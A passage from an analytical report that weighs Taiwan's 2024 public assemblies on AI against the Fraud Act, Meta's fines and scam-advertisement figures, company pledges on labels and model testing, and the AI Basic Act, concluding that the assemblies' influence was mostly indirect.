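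The details also vary between accounts. Tang has said that a language model combined the ideas from 45 rooms into the package after five hours of deliberation. The platform recorded far shorter discussions, and in Tang's 2024 account staff read the records themselves. Tang has also said that advertisements were regulated two months after the assembly. That timing matches the electronic signature law, which the legislature passed in May, but its bill predated the assembly. The Fraud Act passed nearly four months after the assembly, and its verification duty took effect more than nine months after it.

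The table sets each main provision beside the earlier record and the survey.

| Provision | Before the assembly | Closest survey proposal | Assembly's likely part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify all advertisers | Law for financial advertisements; extension planned | None | Supported an existing plan |
| Disclose the payer | Identity checks on political advertisements | None | No visible influence |
| Disclose deepfakes in advertisements | No earlier plan known | Labels on AI content | Showed public support; may have shaped the rule |
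| Remove scams and suspend accounts | Regulators wanted Meta to respond within 24 hours | Suspend serious offenders | Showed support for suspension |
| Pay victims' losses | Law for investment scams; extension planned | Heavy fines | Helped justify going further |
| Slow or block platforms | No earlier plan known | Suspend offending AI systems | Possible source, unconfirmed |

Slowing connections is the idea most likely to have come from participants. They asked the experts how Taiwan could make foreign companies pay fines, and slowing a platform's traffic is one answer because it works even on a company with no assets in the country. Someone may well have suggested it at one of the tables, but only the unpublished transcripts could confirm this. If someone did, the Act went further than the version Tang recalls, which was to slow connections to a platform's videos without censoring them.

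Tang's claim to have persuaded legislators is more plausible than the claim about where the ideas came from. No party had a majority in the legislature, so evidence that voters of every party wanted tougher rules would have been useful. That evidence may even have encouraged the government to extend liability to every kind of fraudulent advertisement. But the legislature had already amended several laws against fraud, Tang believed that all three parties supported the signature bill, and helping victims of fake celebrity advertisements was unlikely to be controversial. The evidence that the assembly changed votes comes from Tang, and the bill might well have passed without the assembly.

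### Fines and effects

The ministry first fined Meta in May 2025, over two Facebook advertisements that did not name the client or payer. The Taipei Times reported a fine of NT$500,000 for each. The ministry's English statement gives NT$50,000, which must be an error because the Act sets a minimum of NT$200,000. The day before the announcement, the opposition legislator Hung Meng-kai complained that the ministry was slow to act on 15 cases reported to the police. Huang Yen-nun, Tang's successor, replied that the police had passed on the cases only that month, and that Meta had removed the other advertisements within 24 hours.

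Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, a small sum for the company. Its staff had estimated that, before the new rules, advertisements worth $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18 percent of its business there, broke Meta's own policies on false advertising or banned products. The threat of larger fines mattered much more. According to the documents in Carrier Management, regulators warned Meta that each unverified scam advertisement would cost it $180,000. Staff calculated that the fines for refusing to comply would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

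The ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had cut investment scam advertisements by 96 percent and impersonation advertisements by 94 percent. Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29 percent in the places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Both findings could be right, because Meta tested verification alone, while the ministry counted two particular kinds of scam and its figures also reflect an AI system that scans advertisements, a website where the public can report them, and the other duties in the Act. Still, the gap is a good reason not to credit the whole fall to verification, the rule most closely tied to Tang's account.

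The ministry's percentages are also hard to check without the counts behind them, and official counts can miss many advertisements. Yu Ying-fu, a lawyer writing in the Taipei Times, quoted a police officer's figure of 140,000 fake advertisements that the authorities ordered platforms to remove between January 2023 and July 2024. Meta says that it alone removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, about fifty times as many per month. Many of those may never have reached a user, but a fall in the advertisements that officials notice may not mean an equal fall in the total.

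Some of the harm also moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its systems showed the same advertisements more often in the advertiser's other target countries. According to a Meta document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and the harm would be too. The company recovered much of the lost income this way. Its staff concluded that only worldwide verification would stop the scams from moving, but Meta decided against paying roughly $2 billion for it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

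Tang has said that people in Taiwan "simply do not see those deepfake ads anymore" and that "the problem is solved". The most recent figures show that scammers were still buying advertisements. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, published in September 2026, reports that TikTok removed 45,063 scam advertisements after official reports in the six months to March 2026, or about 250 a day. Meta had disabled more than 40,000 accounts used to place fraudulent advertisements. Such numbers can rise because platforms are looking harder, so they do not contradict the ministry's claim of a large fall.

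It is also unclear how much less money people are losing to scams. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* cites a CommonWealth Magazine estimate, from around the time of the first fine, that scams cost people in Taiwan NT$400 million a day, with 70 percent of losses tied to Facebook. Over a year that would be about twenty times the official total for 2022, so the two figures were almost certainly calculated differently. For 2026 the ministry has asked platforms to stop banned advertisers from returning through related accounts, and to warn users about suspicious private messages and friend requests, which scammers can send without buying an advertisement.

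## Company commitments, model testing and the AI Basic Act

The Fraud Act dealt with advertisements, but most of what the assembly's participants wanted concerned AI in general. For those requests, the ministry at first had to ask companies to cooperate, and later relied on a basic law that the council drafted. In response, the companies mostly described what they were already doing. The law resembles several of the public's requests, but nothing in the public record shows that its drafters took them from the assemblies.

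### What the companies answered

On 17 April 2024, Tang asked Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to label AI interactions and cite sources, suspend persistent deceivers, and build marks of origin into their tools. Tang told them "I'm not speaking as a regulator here", according to the transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Nobody rejected the requests outright.

Google reported the most measures. Its representative, Anita Chen, said YouTube had since March required creators to disclose realistic material made or altered with AI, and had put a more prominent label on videos about news, health, elections or finance. Google also added an invisible watermark, SynthID, to the images its consumer tools produced. YouTube might eventually remove videos by creators who kept hiding their use of AI, or suspend those creators from its partner programme, but Chen could not say when these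 penalties would begin.

OpenAI's Teddy Lee said the company's image generator attached data to each picture identifying the tool that made it, but admitted that taking a screenshot would remove the data. ChatGPT could link to news sources when it searched the web. Tang pointed out that this differed from checking a finished answer against other sources, which Google's chatbot offered.

Meta's Max Chen questioned the link between AI and deception. Meta judged posts by the harm they did, whether or not AI had made them, and reduced the reach of people who repeatedly posted false claims before removing them. This was close to what participants had supported, since the survey proposal on suspending users covered serious violations in general. Meta was weaker on labels, because people posting ordinary content had no tool yet to disclose AI use. Microsoft, which replied in writing after the meeting,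 saw a benefit in requiring labels "in important scenarios" and said it would deal with illegal uses under its user terms.

Almost all of this predated the assembly. Google had announced the YouTube rule in December 2023, and Microsoft cited principles from 2018 and promises it had made to the White House. Max Chen added that participants in Meta's own public forum, held in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain, had raised similar concerns. The meeting therefore gives little evidence that the assembly changed the companies' plans. The most specific new offer came from Lee, whose team was willing to work with the ministry on local resources, such as suicide hotlines, that ChatGPT could direct Taiwanese users to.

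### Access to models for testing

Tang's other aim was to let the AI Evaluation Center (AIEC) test the companies' language models. The ministry had launched the centre on 6 December 2023 at an event that Meta and Microsoft attended, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). The ministry's testing guidelines, *AI 產品與系統評測參考指引*, explain that setting up the centre was a task in the government's AI action plan for 2023 to 2026. The March 2024 assembly had no part in creating the centre but could influence what it tested.

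Tang wanted access to new models shortly before their release. The centre would send questions to a model and receive its answers through an API, a connection between programs, so it would never hold the model itself. If a new version had become worse at something that mattered in Taiwan, the centre could warn the developer before the public started using it.

Questions sent to Google beforehand had asked it to "submit" its model. Anita Chen of Google said this could conflict with privacy, security and trade secrets, and that the company preferred to publish documents on a model's intended uses and known risks. When Tang explained that API access would be enough, Chen agreed to take the idea back to colleagues. Microsoft said it licensed its language model and was not in a position to comment, so Tang turned to OpenAI, which supplied the model.

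Lee said OpenAI already gave outside researchers API credits and could probably do something similar for the centre after consulting the team that ran that programme. Meta's language models were free to download, so the centre could test them without asking. Max Chen was happy to see the results and promised to show the centre's standards to the team behind Meta's chatbot, but did not agree to make meeting them a condition of the chatbot's launch in Taiwan.

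Tang summed this up as "essentially two commitments", from OpenAI and Meta. In its press release, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs more accurately called it "preliminary agreement". The ministry also said that the participating companies had been positive about testing, which overstates how positive Google was.

By the end of 2025 the centre had tested 90 products and models that companies had submitted and, on its own initiative, 77 open models from large international companies, according to the ministry's April 2026 report to the legislature. The ministry's October 2025 report named the chip designer MediaTek and Hon Hai's research institute among the Taiwanese partners. The April report mentions no early access to an unreleased model from OpenAI, Google or any other company. As Tang had told the companies, the centre doesn't need permission to test open models, so it could have tested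 those 77 without the meeting. Testing open models also can't replace early access to closed ones, because without that access users may encounter a fault before the centre does.

### What the centre measures

The centre took its criteria from American, European and international standards, and Tang divided them by whether software could check them. Vocabulary was the simplest example. Asked to translate "please give me some potato" into Taiwanese Mandarin, a model should write 馬鈴薯, not 土豆, the usual word in China. The centre would show developers a sample of such questions and keep the rest for its own tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them.

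Other criteria, such as whether an answer is fair or supports information integrity, could not be checked against a dictionary and needed input from experts or the public. Tang said the ministry was holding assemblies to learn, for example, how Taiwanese society wanted to define integrity, so that the centre could include that definition in later tests.

Most participants in the March assembly wanted the centre to test language models for information integrity, but the survey had no question about what a model would have to do to pass. The most useful proposal for a tester was that generative AI should draw on diverse sources. A tester could score this by counting the independent sources behind an answer, but would still have to decide how many were enough and whether a poor source should count. Participants would have needed to compare actual chatbot answers to help with those decisions.

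Information integrity does not appear among the centre's main published criteria. Taiwan News reports that Lin Yi-ching, who became minister in 2025, said the centre had assessed 163 language models on their comprehension of traditional Chinese, understanding of Taiwanese society, and alignment with Taiwan's values. The tests use questions from the university entrance examination and questions about values. Wang reports in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that a model from the company APMIC came first on the "Taiwan values" measure in an evaluation published on 6 May 2026.

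An assembly could have helped most with the values score. Engineers can look up the local word for potato, but people in Taiwan disagree about values, and somebody has to choose which answers earn points. The ministry's April 2026 report does not explain who wrote the questions or whether the workshops influenced them. The ministry plans for the centre to help other ministries develop tests concerning children, gender equality and human rights, which raise the same problem of choosing which answers earn points.

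### The guiding document for TAIDE

TAIDE, the publicly funded language model, was one of the first models the centre tested. Tang told the companies that the 2023 workshops had "co-created" constitutional documents, or written principles for how the model should behave, for training it. According to SayIt's transcript, Tang also told British officials that the principles had helped to build reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give more answers like those that score well.

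The workshops ended in early September 2023, early enough to have influenced the pilot version of TAIDE that was available to download by April 2024. Participants also made suggestions that a training team could use, such as stating where material came from. But Tang did not tell the companies which proposals had gone into the documents. Tang compared the work to Anthropic's but, unlike Anthropic, offered no test of what difference the public's principles had made.

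TAIDE was also the council's project, which makes it harder to rely on the ministry's account of how the team trained it. The Control Yuan investigated the project's training data and found that the team had collected it largely alone and without a systematic plan. The team had only 58 datasets from public bodies, two of which were complete on the government's open data site. The investigators blamed the ministry for failing to make better use of government data, and the cabinet for poor coordination. They did not examine the guiding document, and a short list of principles is much easier to share than a large body of text. Still, cooperation seems to have been weak in an area where the ministry had a lot to offer.

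The ministry has since addressed the shortage by opening a collection of training text for Taiwanese models on 24 December 2025. The collection held more than 3,000 datasets by April 2026. The ministry also issued licence terms meant to reduce copyright disputes. The Control Yuan's criticism is a more likely reason for the change than the workshops, although the workshops had discussed both open data and intellectual property.

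### How Taiwan wrote the AI Basic Act

The council published its draft of the AI Basic Act on 15 July 2024, about two months after Tang left office, and invited public comments for 60 days, according to K&L Gates' *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, dates the end of the consultation to 13 September. TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024) reports that the draft had 18 articles and already covered risk classification, labels on AI output, disclosure and accountability. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a civil society group, argued in its submission that people's rights needed recognition in law and a system that could enforce them.

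The cabinet transferred the bill to the ministry on 26 February 2025 and approved a version on 28 August. The legislature passed the Act on 23 December. President Lai Ching-te promulgated it on 14 January 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*.

Although the ministry had taken over the bill, the Act makes the council the central authority. The council also provides the staff for a national AI strategy committee led by the premier, which must meet at least once a year and approve national guidelines. 再米 (2026) noted in a June opinion article, *政府AI治理應明定權責與補救程序*, that the cabinet had set up the committee. The ministry's main tasks are to classify AI risks, provide or recommend ways of testing AI, and help other ministries write their own rules.

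Those other ministries are responsible for most of the regulation. The health ministry, for example, would consider the risks of an AI tool that reads medical scans and write any rules needed. If it decided, after consulting the digital ministry, that the tool was high-risk, the tool would have to carry clear warnings. The government has until January 2028 to bring its existing laws into line with the Act. In the meantime, Li and Hsiung point out in *AI Watch*, the Act itself imposes no obligations on the private sector.

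The ministry published its risk classification on 7 July 2026. CNA's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026) reports that the classification has 20 categories in three groups: faults in the technology, problems in how people use it, and effects on society and the environment. *Day 4｜MODA 風險分類框架 × GCP 原生控制對照* (Fngi, 2026), a blog post on using the classification, says the categories include false information and deepfake fraud. It also notes that the ministry sorts risks by type, whereas the European Union's AI law ranks them by severity. Taiwan's AI rules therefore now cover the assembly's subject, but as something for officials to consider, with no fixed standard that companies must meet.

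### Comparing the Act with the public's requests

| What participants wanted | What the Act provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI content and named sources | Appropriate disclosure or labels for AI output | A duty to name sources |
| Final judgment by humans | Respect for human autonomy; room for human oversight | A right to have a person decide |
| Training for officials who use AI | AI education in public bodies; risk assessments of government AI | Training as a condition of use |
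| Clear limits for businesses | Risk-based rules from each ministry | Most of the limits themselves |
| Close study of legal liability | Rules on liability and compensation for high-risk uses | The details |
| Heavy fines and suspension of harmful AI | Restrictions or bans under other laws | Fines of its own |
| A continuing public role in AI policy | Civil groups on the national committee; consultation on testing methods | A role for randomly chosen citizens |

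The similarities are real but general. The council's draft already included the articles on labels and accountability before the ministry took over, and lawmakers could have found such principles in many other sources. The ministry says it studied policy in the European Union, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and the Act requires it to follow international standards when classifying risks. Taiwan would probably have adopted similar wording even without the assemblies.

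It would be better evidence of influence if the Act had adopted more unusual requests. Voters in 2023 wanted AI content to name its sources, and most participants in 2024 wanted an independent civic group to oversee fact-checking, but the Act includes neither idea. This does not prove that officials ignored them, because a framework law leaves the details for later. In October 2025 the ministry was planning guidance on marking AI-generated images, which could still meet part of the request for labels.

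The clearest documented connection between the assemblies and the Act is on the ministry's page about the assemblies, where it mentions that the cabinet was drafting the Act and says it hopes its work with CIP will give policymakers important information. The council's minister also attended the Tainan workshop and may have remembered what people said there. Neither fact shows that a participant's proposal led to an article of the Act.

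### Consultation after Tang

In April 2024 Tang told the companies that the ministry aimed to hold at least two assemblies a year. The ministry's April 2026 report is about 50 pages long and covers topics as varied as undersea cables and fraud with video game credits, but it mentions no alignment assembly or deliberative poll. The report might have omitted a small event, but it would almost certainly have included a regular series of assemblies.

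The ministry has mainly consulted experts and companies instead. It invited 57 people from industry, universities and research institutes to an advisory council on the digital economy, which held a preliminary meeting in July 2025 and a formal one in August. *Public‑Private Collaboration to Foster Trustworthy AI Governance and Development*, the ministry's account of the August meeting, describes the July meeting as a source of "broad public input", although the participants were invited specialists. Members discussed how to build up the software industry, train workers and obtain local-language data. Their discussions dealt much less with the questions about platforms and penalties that the 2024 participants had debated.

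The public could still send written comments on bills. In 2025 the ministry accepted them for two months on a bill to increase data sharing, which it announced in *Draft Act on Promoting the Development of Data Innovation and Utilization*. Anyone can comment, but people who follow legislation or belong to an organised group are the most likely to. The text messages of 2024 reached people who would not have looked for a draft law, even if most did not reply.

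The ministry consulted experts and industry on the risk classification. At the legislature's request, it also worked with specialists and the responsible agencies to study how AI affects children, human rights and gender equality. All three studies put deepfakes among the top three risks, according to CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026). Ordinary participants in the assemblies had also worried about convincing fakes, so the experts seem to have reached much the same view on this point without an assembly. Experts are less likely to be a good substitute for an assembly on questions that technical knowledge does not settle, such as how far to punish platforms or what counts as a Taiwanese value.

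Volunteers also help build public services. In 2025 the ministry matched teams of civic-minded programmers with four local governments to work on problems such as booking assessments for young children with developmental delays. This gives some citizens direct influence over the services they use, but not over the rules for AI. The ministry is still interested in public participation more broadly. Its *International AI Expert Exchange* lists the subject among the topics staff discussed in January 2026 with Arisa Ema, a Japanese specialist in AI governance.
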